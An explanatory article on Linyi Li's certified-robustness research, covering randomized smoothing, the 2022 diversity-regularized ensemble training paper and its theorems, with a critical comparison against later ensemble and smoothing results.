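# Linyi Li's work on certified robustness: diverse ensembles and logical reasoning

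## Certified robustness and why Linyi Li works on it

Certified robustness is a proof that no alteration of a given input, up to a stated size, changes a machine-learning model's answer. Computer scientists want such proofs because neural networks that classify photographs very well also fail badly on photographs altered too slightly for a person to notice. Linyi Li, an assistant professor at Simon Fraser University in Canada, has published on the subject since 2019. In two 2022 papers, Linyi Li, Zhuolin Yang, Bo Li and others looked for ways to prove more robustness than a single network allows. One paper combines several networks that differ in a particular respect, and the other attaches logical rules to the networks.

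### Adversarial examples and broken defences

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters, and can therefore calculate which change to each pixel most lowers the score of the correct class. In *SoK*, their survey of the field, Linyi Li, Tao Xie and Bo Li (2020) report that good attacks succeed almost every time against networks with ordinary training.

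The obvious remedy is to train the network on such inputs. In adversarial training, the most successful defence of this kind, the developer generates adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training set. The developer then attacks the finished network and counts how often it still answers correctly. But an attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attack is weak, and the count does not separate the two. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke many of the published defences. An attacker who knows how a defence works can design a new attack to get around it, but the defender has tested only against attacks that already existed.

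A certificate covers every alteration within the stated size, including those nobody has thought of yet. The survey gives the exact condition in terms of the confidence margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its score for a rival class. If the smallest margin within distance r of the input is above zero for every rival class, no alteration shorter than r can change the answer. An attack gives an upper bound on this minimum, since the margin at any altered input it finds is at least as large as the minimum, while a certification method gives a lower bound.

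Finding the minimum exactly is NP-complete for common networks, so the time it takes can grow exponentially with network size. Most methods instead compute a lower bound on the margin. They never certify an input that has an adversarial example nearby, but they may fail to certify an input that has none.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier on top of the network without analysing the network itself. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input, has the network classify each copy, and returns the most frequent answer. The noise is Gaussian, so each pixel value shifts by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The certificate applies to this smoothed classifier, not to the underlying network.

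Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter did not invent the technique, but they proved the guarantee that later work relies on. Suppose that the network gives the top class on at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every alteration whose length is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Length here means L2, or Euclidean, distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ is a standard look-up on the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a given share, it returns the point below which that share of the curve lies. Half the curve lies below 0, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and a bare majority certifies nothing. About 99% lies below 2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

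With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is therefore 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Cohen and colleagues point out that an alteration of length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a hundred pixels by 25 steps each, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

When an attacker shifts the input by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap heavily if δ is short compared with σ. The proof assumes only that the network gives the top class on a share p of the old cloud. In the worst case, the classifier that fits this description has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even that classifier gives the top class on the new cloud with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given point. This probability is above one half exactly when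 ‖δ‖ is less than R = σΦ⁻¹(p). The proof doesn't depend on the network's architecture, so the method works for networks of any size. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its answer just beyond R.

Measuring p exactly would take infinitely many noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues instead drew 100 copies to guess the top class, then 100,000 fresh ones to estimate how often the network predicts it. From the second count they computed a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence, and used it in place of p in the formula. If the network predicts the guessed class for 99,000 of the 100,000 copies, the bound is about 0.989 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is about 1.15, compared with 1.16 if p were exactly 0.99. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains.

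Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all n copies get the same answer, the true p could be slightly below 1. The best lower bound at confidence 1 − α is α^(1/n), because for any smaller p a unanimous result would have had a probability below α. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of that is about 3.8. So the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ = 0.5, even for a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. Ten times as many samples would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ. Sampling is also slow. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes.

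More noise raises the ceiling much faster, but it also lowers accuracy. Researchers usually measure this loss with certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier both answers correctly and certifies at a given radius. The answer has to be checked separately because a classifier can certify a wrong one. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25. The best figure was 37% at radius 1.0, with σ = 0.5, and 12% at radius 3.0, with σ = 1. Over the same three noise levels, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 67% to 57% and then to 44%.

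The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier with its exact probabilities, but a deployed system estimates those probabilities from a finite sample. An attacker who stays inside the radius cannot change the true majority class, but can push its probability so close to one half that the system often abstains.

### Linyi Li's route to the subject

Linyi Li received a bachelor's degree from Tsinghua University in 2018 and then a doctorate in computer science from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, advised by Bo Li and co-advised by Tao Xie. J. Zico Kolter, a coauthor of the smoothing theorem, was on the doctoral committee. In the acknowledgments of the thesis, *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale* (2023), Linyi Li traces the interest in certification to a 2018 visit to Kolter's office. Linyi Li's curriculum vitae lists a year at ByteDance, working on training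 data and evaluation for large language models, before the move to Simon Fraser University in August 2024.

The survey with Xie and Bo Li appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023. It sorts the known certification and training methods into a taxonomy and comes with software that runs more than twenty of them. Linyi Li has also worked on methods that, unlike smoothing, analyse a network's internals, and co-led the team that won the 2023 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition with the verifier α,β-CROWN.

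Linyi Li argues for worst-case guarantees on practical grounds. In the thesis, Li gives the examples of an attacker who rotates a camera or puts small stickers on road signs, so that a self-driving car misreads what is in front of it. Li argues that testing by attack brings "a false sense of trustworthiness", and that certification is most urgent where errors are dangerous, as in driving, facial recognition, malware detection and the control of physical machinery. In the earlier *Research Statement*, Li poses the long-range question of whether AI systems can become as certifiably trustworthy as humans on large real-world tasks.

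These examples fall outside the radius in the smoothing theorem, because a photograph that has been rotated or has a conspicuous sticker in it is usually far from the original in L2 distance. For rotation, scaling and similar changes, Linyi Li and others built a separate method called TSS, which adds randomness to the angle or scale instead of the pixels. On ImageNet, TSS certified more than 30% of photographs against any rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction, according to *Our Mission*, a page of the Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (TAI) Lab that Linyi Li leads at Simon Fraser.

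### Limits that Linyi Li concedes

Linyi Li and colleagues describe the main obstacle as a trade-off between scalability and tightness. Exact methods can handle about 100,000 neurons in networks trained to be easy to certify, and about 10,000 in others. Faster methods handle larger networks but certify radii smaller than the true ones. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the true radius. Their survey also covers some verifiers that are exact in theory but ignore rounding errors in computer arithmetic, which an attacker can exploit to obtain a false certificate.

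Smoothing scales best, and in the survey's comparison only smoothing certified anything on ImageNet. It is weakest for the L∞ distance, which limits the largest change to any one pixel value instead of the total change. An L2 radius is normally converted to an L∞ radius by dividing it by the square root of the number of pixel values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, so the radius of 1.16 from the worked case shrinks to 0.003, less than a single step on the scale from 0 to 255. Several groups have proved that methods which use only the class probabilities under noise cannot do much better on large images. In the research statement, Linyi Li reports a partial solution, in which a method that also counts answers under a second noise distribution can escape this barrier under mild conditions.

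In August 2022, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, was 40% against L∞ changes of 8 steps. The best networks stayed above 65% accuracy under strong attacks of the same kind and exceeded 90% on unaltered images. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack may come partly from real vulnerabilities that the attacks missed and partly from loose proofs. The research statement also lists drawbacks that Linyi Li considers understudied: slower training, slower answers and lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

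In the thesis, Linyi Li acknowledges that certification methods usually fit one property at a time, so a proof of robustness to noise does not prove fairness. The work is also limited in scale, certifying systems with up to millions of parameters.

### From image classifiers to language models

That last figure is small beside a large language model, which has billions of parameters. Linyi Li discussed certification for such models in a talk at the AAAI conference in 2025. *Certified Trustworthiness in the Era of Large Language Models*, the talk's abstract, lists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce harmful output, among the threats. Its claims about certification are modest. It outlines a discussion of how to scale the methods up, with "some preliminary results", and uses the word "envisioning" for certifiable trustworthiness in language models. Certification is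 difficult here partly because a certificate needs a stated set of alterations, and a jailbreak need not resemble any particular harmless prompt.

Publications since then have not developed the outline. TAI Lab's publication list for 2025 has the talk abstract and two papers on certification, one about systems that fuse several sensors and one about sparse networks. Neither paper certifies a language model. According to Linyi Li's web page, updated in August 2026, the papers Li had accepted at three major conferences that year are about language model benchmarking and explainable AI. One of them, PR-XAI, scores how much each word of a text contributed to a model's classification, which explains the classification but provides no guarantee. TAI Lab still describes its mission as promoting trustworthy and aligned artificial general intelligence "with a focus on certifiability".

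### Who wrote the two papers of 2022

Linyi Li had different roles in the two papers. *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, presented at ICLR in 2022, has six authors, with Zhuolin Yang and Linyi Li marked as equal first contributors. Its training method, Diversity-Regularized Training (DRT), became a chapter of Linyi Li's thesis. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*, presented at NeurIPS the same year, introduced the sensing-reasoning pipeline, in which logical rules correct the outputs of neural networks. Linyi Li is the fifth of its eleven authors but was not listed on an earlier preprint, and the thesis has no chapter on this paper. Bo Li is the last author of both papers.

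## When an ensemble is provably harder to fool than one model

An ensemble is a classifier that combines the outputs of several models, called its base models. Combining models helps against an attacker only if the same alteration does not fool all of them, and often it does. Researchers call it transfer when an adversarial example built against one network also fools another. Kariyappa and Qureshi tried to reduce transfer by penalising base models whose gradients point the same way (*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, 2019). A model's gradient at an input points in the direction of change that raises some quantity fastest (here the training loss), and its length is the rate of increase.

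*TRS* (Yang, Linyi Li and colleagues, 2021) proves lower and upper bounds on the probability that an attack transfers between two models. Both bounds depend on the angle between the models' gradients and on how quickly those gradients change with the input. *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (Yang, Linyi Li and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions for certifying that no alteration to the input shorter than a given length r can change an ensemble's answer.

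### Two ways to combine models

Each base model gives every class a score between 0 and 1, and its scores add up to 1. A weighted ensemble multiplies each model's scores by a fixed positive weight, adds the results for each class and returns the class with the highest total. With equal weights, this is the same as averaging the scores. A max-margin ensemble returns the prediction of whichever base model has the largest gap between its top two class scores on that input.

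Suppose one model scores a picture 0.75 for cat and 0.25 for dog, while two others give 0.35 for cat and 0.65 for dog. The average scores are 0.48 for cat and 0.52 for dog, so averaging predicts dog. The max-margin ensemble predicts cat because the first model's margin of 0.5 is larger than the others' 0.3. With only two classes and two equally weighted models, the two rules always agree except in ties.

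### The condition on gradients and margins

Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper concerns the weighted ensemble. Let x₀ be an input that the ensemble classifies correctly, and let mⱼ be base model j's confidence margin over one rival class. The gradient ∇mⱼ points in the direction in which that margin grows fastest, and wⱼ is the model's weight. The smoothness bound β limits curvature. If the input moves a distance d, the gradient of any class score changes by at most βd, so a linear model has β = 0.

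The ensemble is robust within distance r if, for every rival class,

‖Σ wⱼ∇mⱼ(x₀)‖ ≤ (1/r) Σ wⱼmⱼ(x₀) − βr Σ wⱼ.

Conversely, if the ensemble is robust within distance r, then for every rival class

‖Σ wⱼ∇mⱼ(x₀)‖ ≤ (1/r) Σ wⱼmⱼ(x₀) + βr Σ wⱼ.

The left side is the length of the combined gradient, the fastest rate at which an attacker near x₀ can reduce the combined margin. The first term on the right is the rate that would reduce that margin to zero over a distance r. The last term accounts for curvature.

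The proof uses a Taylor expansion. Let the weights add up to 1, and let M be the combined margin, g its gradient and G the length of g. After an alteration δ, the margin is approximately M + g·δ, with an error that depends on how much the gradient changes. A margin is the difference of two scores, so its gradient can change by at most 2β per unit of distance, and the error is at most ½ · 2β‖δ‖² = β‖δ‖². An alteration of length r lowers the approximation most when it points directly against g, which gives M − rG. The smallest margin within distance r therefore lies between M − rG − βr² and M − rG + βr². If the lower bound is at least zero, the rival class cannot score higher, and dividing by r gives the first inequality. If the ensemble is robust, the smallest margin is not negative, so the upper bound cannot be negative either, which gives the second.

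The attacker needs only one rival class to overtake the correct one. A photograph of a husky might have a margin of 0.6 over "cat" and 0.05 over "wolf", and if the gradients are similar, "wolf" determines the radius. Yang and colleagues' theorem and proof are correct, but their commentary gets this point wrong. It combines both sides of the inequality into one indicator, for which lower values are better, and then takes the minimum over the rival classes. This selects the rival that is easiest to hold off, but the theorem depends on the hardest.

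### Two linear models

If two linear models each have a margin of 0.4 over a single rival class and a gradient of length 1, each is robust up to a distance of 0.4, because an attacker moving straight against a model's gradient uses up its margin at that distance. Their average also has a margin of 0.4, but its gradient has length cos(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients, so the average is robust up to a distance of 0.4/cos(θ/2).

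| Angle between gradients | Length of average gradient | Radius of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 120° | 0.50 | 0.80 |

At 90°, a step of 0.4 against the first model's gradient brings that model's margin to zero but leaves the second model's at 0.4, so the average is still 0.2. The attacker does better by stepping halfway between the two directions, but each model's margin then falls by only 0.71 per unit of distance. The same half-angle factor appears in the upper bound on transfer in *TRS*. At 180°, the gradients cancel and the formula gives an unlimited radius. No real pair of models could achieve that, because scores confined between 0 and 1 cannot stay linear over long distances.

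### Curved models, more models and the max-margin ensemble

Corollary 1 extends the comparison to models that curve. Suppose two base models are both robust within r, and the cosine of the angle between their gradients is at most cos θ. Then the weighted ensemble is robust to at least

R = r · (1 − Δ)/(1 + Δ) · 1/√(1 − C(1 − cos θ)).

C is 2ab/(a + b)², where a and b are the two models' weighted margins. With several rival classes, C is the smallest such value. C reaches its maximum of ½ when a and b are equal, as in the linear example. The expression under the root is then (1 + cos θ)/2, or cos²(θ/2), and with Δ = 0 the corollary gives exactly the radii in the table.

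Δ is a number from 0 up to 1 that sets how much curvature the corollary allows. The corollary applies only if β is at most Δ times the smaller margin, divided by c²r², where c is the larger of R/r and 1, so Δ = 0 requires β = 0. With Δ = 0.1, β can be at most 0.19, and the perpendicular pair is guaranteed 0.46 instead of 0.57. Once Δ exceeds about 0.17, the corollary no longer guarantees any gain from perpendicular gradients.

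The corollary compares the ensemble with the weaker of its two models, because r is a distance within which both are robust. Yang and colleagues state the result more broadly in their abstract, where they write that an ensemble can always be more certifiably robust than a single base model "under mild conditions". Suppose the first linear model stays the same and the second has a gradient of length 0.4, perpendicular to the first model's. The second model alone is then robust to a distance of 1.0, but the plain average only to 0.74. Giving the second model about six times the weight of the first raises the ensemble's distance to 1.08, slightly more than that of the second model alone.

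Petrov, Eiras and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying Ensembles*, object that this paper and several others do not quantify the improvement. That is a little harsh, since Corollary 1 does contain a factor, though only for two sufficiently smooth models. They find that the gain shrinks as the base models become more robust. They also find that an ensemble can fail to certify alterations that all its members certify, and in the worst case certifies none. This cannot happen when the members agree, as they do in Corollary 1, because if both models keep a non-negative margin for the correct class everywhere within r, so does any weighted sum of them.

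Proposition B.1 covers larger ensembles formed by merging two weighted ensembles. If both satisfy the first inequality of Theorem 1 at radius r, and their combined gradients are nonzero and not along the same line, the merged ensemble is robust to some radius larger than r. The proof adds the two inequalities and then uses the strict triangle inequality, by which the sum of two vectors pointing in different directions is shorter than their lengths added together. The proposition doesn't quantify the gain or cover adding a weak model that fails the inequality. In the linear example, an ensemble of N models with mutually perpendicular gradients is robust to radius 0.4√N, which is 0.69 for three models and 0.80 for four.

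For the max-margin ensemble, Theorem 3 gives similar conditions, but only for two base models. The ensemble is correct if, for every pair of rival classes, same or different, the first model's margin over one and the second model's margin over the other add up to at least zero. This sum is smooth, so the Taylor argument works again. The converse also assumes that each model ranks the correct class first or second throughout the region. With three or more models, the rule of following the most confident one no longer reduces to such a sum, but Yang and colleagues conjecture that the pattern continues.

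They also compare the two ensembles on noisy inputs and conclude that the max-margin ensemble is more robust when attacks transfer easily between the base models, while the weighted ensemble is more robust when they do not. They base this comparison on lower bounds on the probability of a correct answer. They also assume that the base models' scores for the correct class are statistically independent, which is hard to believe of networks trained on the same photographs.

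### Are diverse gradients "sufficient and necessary"?

Yang and colleagues describe diverse gradients and large confidence margins as "sufficient and necessary conditions" for a certifiably robust ensemble of smooth models, but their Theorem 1 supports only a weaker claim.

The theorem's first inequality is sufficient for robustness, and the second is necessary. With weights that add up to 1, their right-hand sides differ by 2βr, and an ensemble that satisfies only the second may or may not be robust. For example, if the perpendicular pair has a small curvature, β = 0.25, the first inequality guarantees robustness up to a distance of 0.48 and the second rules it out beyond 0.78, which leaves the distances in between undecided. With β = 1, the guarantee shrinks to 0.37, and the second inequality holds at every distance, so it never rules out robustness. The authors acknowledge the gap and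 say that the condition becomes coarse when r is large. The two inequalities coincide only for linear models.

A second difficulty would remain even for linear models. The theorem limits the length of the combined gradient, which can be small because each model's gradient is small. Two identical models with margin 0.4 and gradients of length 0.5 have no diversity, yet their average is robust within a radius of 0.80, the same as the pair at 120°. Diversity is therefore not necessary for robustness, nor is it sufficient, since perpendicular gradients of length 4 give a radius of only 0.14 at the same margin.

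*TRS* had already made the second half of this point. If two models' decision boundaries are jagged enough, they can lie arbitrarily close together even when the models' gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 0.01. An ensemble trained with a penalty only on similar gradients classified 0.0% of the attacked images correctly. Adding a penalty on large gradients near each image, which made the models smoother, raised this to 50.5%. These figures are accuracies under attack, not certificates, but they show that perpendicular gradients alone may give little protection.

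In reply to the point about small gradients, Yang and colleagues argue that shrinking every model's gradient reduces expressive power, the ability to represent complicated boundaries between classes, so in practice the combined gradient has to be reduced mainly through diversity. This is a reasonable argument about training, but it is not part of the theorem, and later work supports it only in part. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that when the classes are far enough apart, some network is perfectly accurate and can be certified using only a limit on its rate of change. Small gradients therefore need not reduce accuracy in principle, though the proof does not show that training will find such a network. *LOTOS* (2024) reports experiments that favour Yang and colleagues' argument. Lowering the limit on each model's rate of change made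 the models more robust individually but also more alike, so attacks transferred between them more often, which hurt the ensemble.

Theorem 1 establishes that, for nearly linear models, robustness depends on the ratio of the combined margin to the length of the combined gradient. Diverse gradients are one way to improve that ratio.

### Why the theorem does not supply the certificates

Ordinary neural networks are far from linear, and their β is so large that Theorem 1 would certify almost nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise to copies of the input and average the model's scores over them. Theorem 2 shows that if the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged scores have a β of at most 2/σ².

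In the proof, the curvature of an averaged score in any direction equals 1/σ² times the difference between two quantities. One is the average score, and the other is the average of the score times the squared noise in that direction, with the noise measured in units of σ. Both lie between 0 and 1, so their difference cannot exceed 1, and 1/σ² is a valid bound. The authors instead add the two upper limits, which gives the looser bound 2/σ². Singla and Feizi (2020) had already proved the tighter bound in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*.

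Even so, the radii are small. At σ = 0.5, Theorem 2 gives β = 8. In the most favourable case, with a combined margin of 1 and a combined gradient of zero, the first inequality becomes 0 ≤ 1/r − 8r, so r can be at most 0.35. The tighter bound raises this to 0.50. No refinement of β could raise it above about 1.02, because Yang and colleagues construct a model for which β cannot be less than about 0.24/σ². Randomized smoothing, which counts answers instead of averaging scores, can certify radii up to 1.9 with the same noise and 100,000 copies.

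Theorem 1 is also hard to use on averaged scores in practice, because it requires estimating their gradient from random samples, and the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of pixel values. The gradient would probably add little anyway. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives the largest radius provable from a smoothed classifier's top-class probability and its gradient together, and finds only a modest improvement over using the probability alone.

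The published certificates therefore come from applying ordinary randomized smoothing to the whole ensemble. Smoothing each base model separately and then following the most confident one would guarantee a radius only halfway between the largest and smallest individual radii. For two models that both answer correctly, with radii of 0.8 and 0.4, the guaranteed radius would be 0.6.

Theorem 1 guides training. It applies to averaged scores, which Yang and colleagues use to approximate the share of noisy copies that get each answer. They do not prove how close the approximation is. A poor approximation could make training less effective but could not make a certificate false, because the smoothing guarantee holds for any classifier.

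## Training an ensemble for diversity, and what it gained

An ensemble of nearly linear models is more robust when its combined margin is large and its combined gradient is small. DRT, the training method of Yang and colleagues, adds a term to the training loss for each of these quantities.

### The DRT objective

DRT fine-tunes base models that have already had ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, each model first made 150 passes through the training images, followed by another 150 with DRT. For each image, a training step goes as follows:

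1. Add Gaussian noise to the image, with the same σ that certification will use later.
2. Have every base model classify the noisy image, and compute each model's ordinary training loss Lᵢ.
3. Find the pairs of models in which both give the correct class.
4. Add two further terms to the loss for each of these pairs.

Let mᵢ be model i's margin between the correct class and its runner-up, the class that it scores second highest. For models i and j, the gradient diversity loss is ‖∇mᵢ + ∇mⱼ‖, and the confidence margin loss is −(mᵢ + mⱼ). Training minimises

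Σ Lᵢ + ρ₁ Σ ‖∇mᵢ + ∇mⱼ‖ − ρ₂ Σ (mᵢ + mⱼ),

where the first sum runs over all models and the other two over the pairs from step 3. The developer chooses the weights ρ₁ and ρ₂.

The gradient diversity loss is the length of the sum of the pair's gradients, so training can lower it by increasing the angle between the gradients or by shrinking them. Yang and colleagues wanted both effects, partly because the angle is hard to optimise on its own.

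Restricting the two terms to correct pairs keeps them meaningful. A model that answers wrongly may rank the correct class second, in which case its "runner-up" is the correct class and mᵢ is zero for every input.

The two models in a pair may have different runner-ups, such as "wolf" and "cat", but Theorem 1 adds margins over the same rival. The loss therefore only approximates the theorem for an averaging ensemble. The authors rejected a single sum over all the models, which would look closer to the theorem, because the models seldom all share a runner-up, especially early in training.

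### Certifying the trained ensemble

After training, Yang and colleagues combine the models and then smooth the ensemble, an order they call Ensemble-before-Smoothing. All three models score each of the 100,000 noisy copies, and the ensemble turns their scores into one answer, which counts as one vote. The standard radius σΦ⁻¹(p) then applies to the ensemble as it would to a single network.

Some other ways of combining certified models can produce false certificates. A cascading ensemble runs its models in a fixed order and returns the answer and certificate of the first model that can certify its answer. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that this certificate can be false even when every model's own certificates are true. Suppose the first model cannot certify an input and the second certifies "cat". At another input within the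 certified distance, the first model may certify "dog", so the cascade answers "dog" inside the region that the "cat" certificate covers.

The authors also built an attack on this weakness and tested it on other researchers' published cascades. One cascade with a supposed certified accuracy of 97% was correct on only 11% of the attacked inputs. Ensemble-before-Smoothing does not have this flaw, because its certificate is based on the ensemble's own votes rather than on a single member's certificate.

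### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Yang and colleagues tested ensembles of three models on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained some base models only on noisy images and others with SmoothAdv, a form of adversarial training adapted to smoothing. They compared these ensembles with MACER, which trains a single model with a reward for larger certified radii, and SWEEN, an ensemble with tuned weights but no diversity training.

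The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. Both ensembles average the scores of SmoothAdv models.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SmoothAdv model | 68.9 | 54.4 | 34.8 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| One MACER model | 79.5 | 55.6 | 35.0 | 23.4 | 17.5 |
| Plain ensemble | 71.8 | 57.8 | 36.2 | 24.2 | 16.0 |
| DRT ensemble | 72.6 | 60.2 | 39.5 | 30.3 | 20.3 |

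The max-margin ensemble, which uses the prediction of its most confident member, scored within half a point of these averages. At radius 2.0, DRT leads the best earlier method, MACER, by 2.8 points. Yang and colleagues give 16.0% as the previous best, which would make the lead 4.3 points, but their own results include 17.5% for MACER.

Each score in the DRT row is the best result at that radius among all the ensembles the authors trained, with three noise levels and several choices of ρ₁ and ρ₂, so no single ensemble achieved them all. The ensemble that certifies 30.3% at radius 1.5 classifies only 56.4% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 61.1% for a plain ensemble at the same noise level. The authors chose the best ensembles using the test images, which favours DRT a little because it had three or four settings at each noise level and the plain ensemble had one. Still, with 1,000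 test images, luck is unlikely to explain a gap of six points.

The ImageNet results are weaker. DRT raised the averaged SmoothAdv ensemble's certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 28.2% to 30.4%, a gain of 11 photographs out of the 500 tested. At radius 1.0 it stayed at 44.4%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 55.2% to 49.8%. The authors had chosen large values of ρ₁ and ρ₂ to do well at large radii.

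### How much of the gain comes from diversity?

Yang and colleagues also trained ensembles with only one of the two extra losses. For CIFAR-10 models trained on noisy images, the plain averaging ensemble reached 15.9% certified accuracy at radius 1.5. The confidence margin loss alone raised this to 17.2%, the gradient diversity loss alone to 20.2%, and both together to 24.9%. On MNIST at radius 2.5, the gradient diversity loss alone raised certified accuracy from 12.9% to 29.0%, as much as both losses together.

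The gradient diversity loss clearly helps, but it may not help by making the models diverse. The authors also took single models out of the DRT ensembles and certified them on their own. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.5:

| Training | One model | Averaging ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 13.6 | 15.9 |
| Noisy images with DRT | 24.2 | 24.9 |
| SmoothAdv | 21.9 | 24.2 |
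| SmoothAdv with DRT | 28.6 | 30.3 |

One DRT model certifies almost as many images as all three together. Combining the models adds 0.7 points in one case and 1.7 in the other, compared with 2.3 points without DRT. DRT probably helps more by improving each model, shortening its gradient and widening its margin, than by pointing the models' gradients in different directions. If the different directions mattered most, most of the benefit should appear only when the models are combined. Yang and colleagues write that the strength of the single models surprised them. Penalising each model's gradient separately rather than in pairs would test this explanation, but their ablations do not include it.

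Their comparison with two earlier diversity methods supports the same conclusion. ADP pushes the models' score vectors apart, while GAL, the method of Kariyappa and Qureshi, penalises the angle between the models' loss gradients but not their length. At radius 1.5 on CIFAR-10, ADP certified 16.8% and GAL 15.4%, close to the plain ensemble's 15.9%. ADP and GAL both did slightly better than DRT on unaltered images.

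### Plain ensembles and reduced variance

Yang and colleagues say plain ensembles usually bring negligible gains of less than two percentage points. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) seem to find the opposite in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, presented at the same conference. Most of their ensembles combine networks that differ only in the random seed used for training. They report that 3 to 10 such networks raise the average certified radius by 5% to 21% over the best single member.

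Their explanation is that noise pushes each model's margin up and down, and averaging cancels the part of this movement that the models do not share. If ζ is the correlation between two models' movements, the variance of an average of k models is

(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k

times the variance of one model. It falls towards ζ as k grows.

Suppose there are two classes, and a model's margin over the noisy copies follows a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The model then classifies 84% of the copies correctly, and its certified radius is σ. With ζ = 0.5, averaging three such models cuts the variance by a third, which raises the share of correct copies to 89% and the radius to 1.22σ. Ten models would give a radius of 1.35σ, and adding more could never raise it above 1.41σ. Horváth and colleagues likewise found that three to five models gave most of the improvement.

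For linear models, this explanation and Theorem 1 are the same. Noise ε changes a linear model's margin by g·ε, where g is its gradient, so the correlation between two models is the cosine of the angle θ between their gradients. If the gradients have equal length, the variance ratio is (1 + cos θ)/2, or cos²(θ/2), and the radius grows by a factor of 1/cos(θ/2), as in the earlier example. DRT tries to lower the correlation through training, while a plain ensemble relies on whatever differences the random seeds produce.

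Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Going from 21.9% to 24.2% is a gain of 2.3 points, or 11% in relative terms. The average certified radius is a mean over all test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. By that measure, the plain ensembles of noise-trained CIFAR-10 models in Yang and colleagues' paper gained about 4% to 6%. Horváth and colleagues' 21% comes from ten noise-trained models instead of three. When they combined ten SmoothAdv models on CIFAR-10, the gain was only 3% at σ = 0.5 and 1% at σ = 1, below the range they advertise.

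The two papers also trained SmoothAdv differently, which matters more for judging DRT. Yang and colleagues trained it against attacks of length 1.0. Horváth and colleagues used the same network design but attacks of length 2.0 at the two higher noise levels, and got much better scores at large radii. At radius 1.5, their single model certified 28.0% at σ = 0.5, and their plain ensemble of ten certified 30.4%, about the same as DRT's 30.3%. At radius 2.0, their single model certified 19.4% and their plain ensemble 19.8%, compared with DRT's 20.3%.

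The comparison is rough because the papers used different numbers of models and test images. DRT also kept somewhat more accuracy on unaltered images, with 56.4% against 52.4% for the ensemble of ten at σ = 0.5. Still, the comparison suggests that a large part of DRT's lead over SmoothAdv came from a weak baseline. Horváth and colleagues did not test DRT, and nobody seems to have compared it since with plain ensembles of equally strong models.

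### The cost of training and certification

Yang and colleagues call DRT's training overhead negligible. On MNIST, a batch of 256 images took 1.86 seconds with SmoothAdv and 2.52 seconds with DRT added, about a third longer. The fine-tuning also doubles the number of passes through the data. DRT without SmoothAdv took 1.04 seconds a batch, so it is a faster alternative to adversarial training.

Certification time grows in proportion to the number of models. Horváth and colleagues needed 8.75 hours to certify 500 ImageNet photographs with one network and 26.2 hours with three. They reduced the computation by drawing samples in stages and stopping once the result was clear, which cut the number of samples by up to a factor of 55. Staged sampling works only if the user fixes the radius in advance. They also skipped the remaining models when the first few agreed. Neither shortcut depends on how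 the models were trained, so both should work for DRT ensembles.

### Certified accuracy since 2022

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches to L2 certification. A Lipschitz network has layers that limit how fast its scores can change with the input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if altering the input changes the vector of scores by at most L times the length of the alteration, the certified radius is the margin between the top two scores divided by √2·L. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the radius is about 0.35. The calculation takes a single run of the network and its result is certain, whereas a smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

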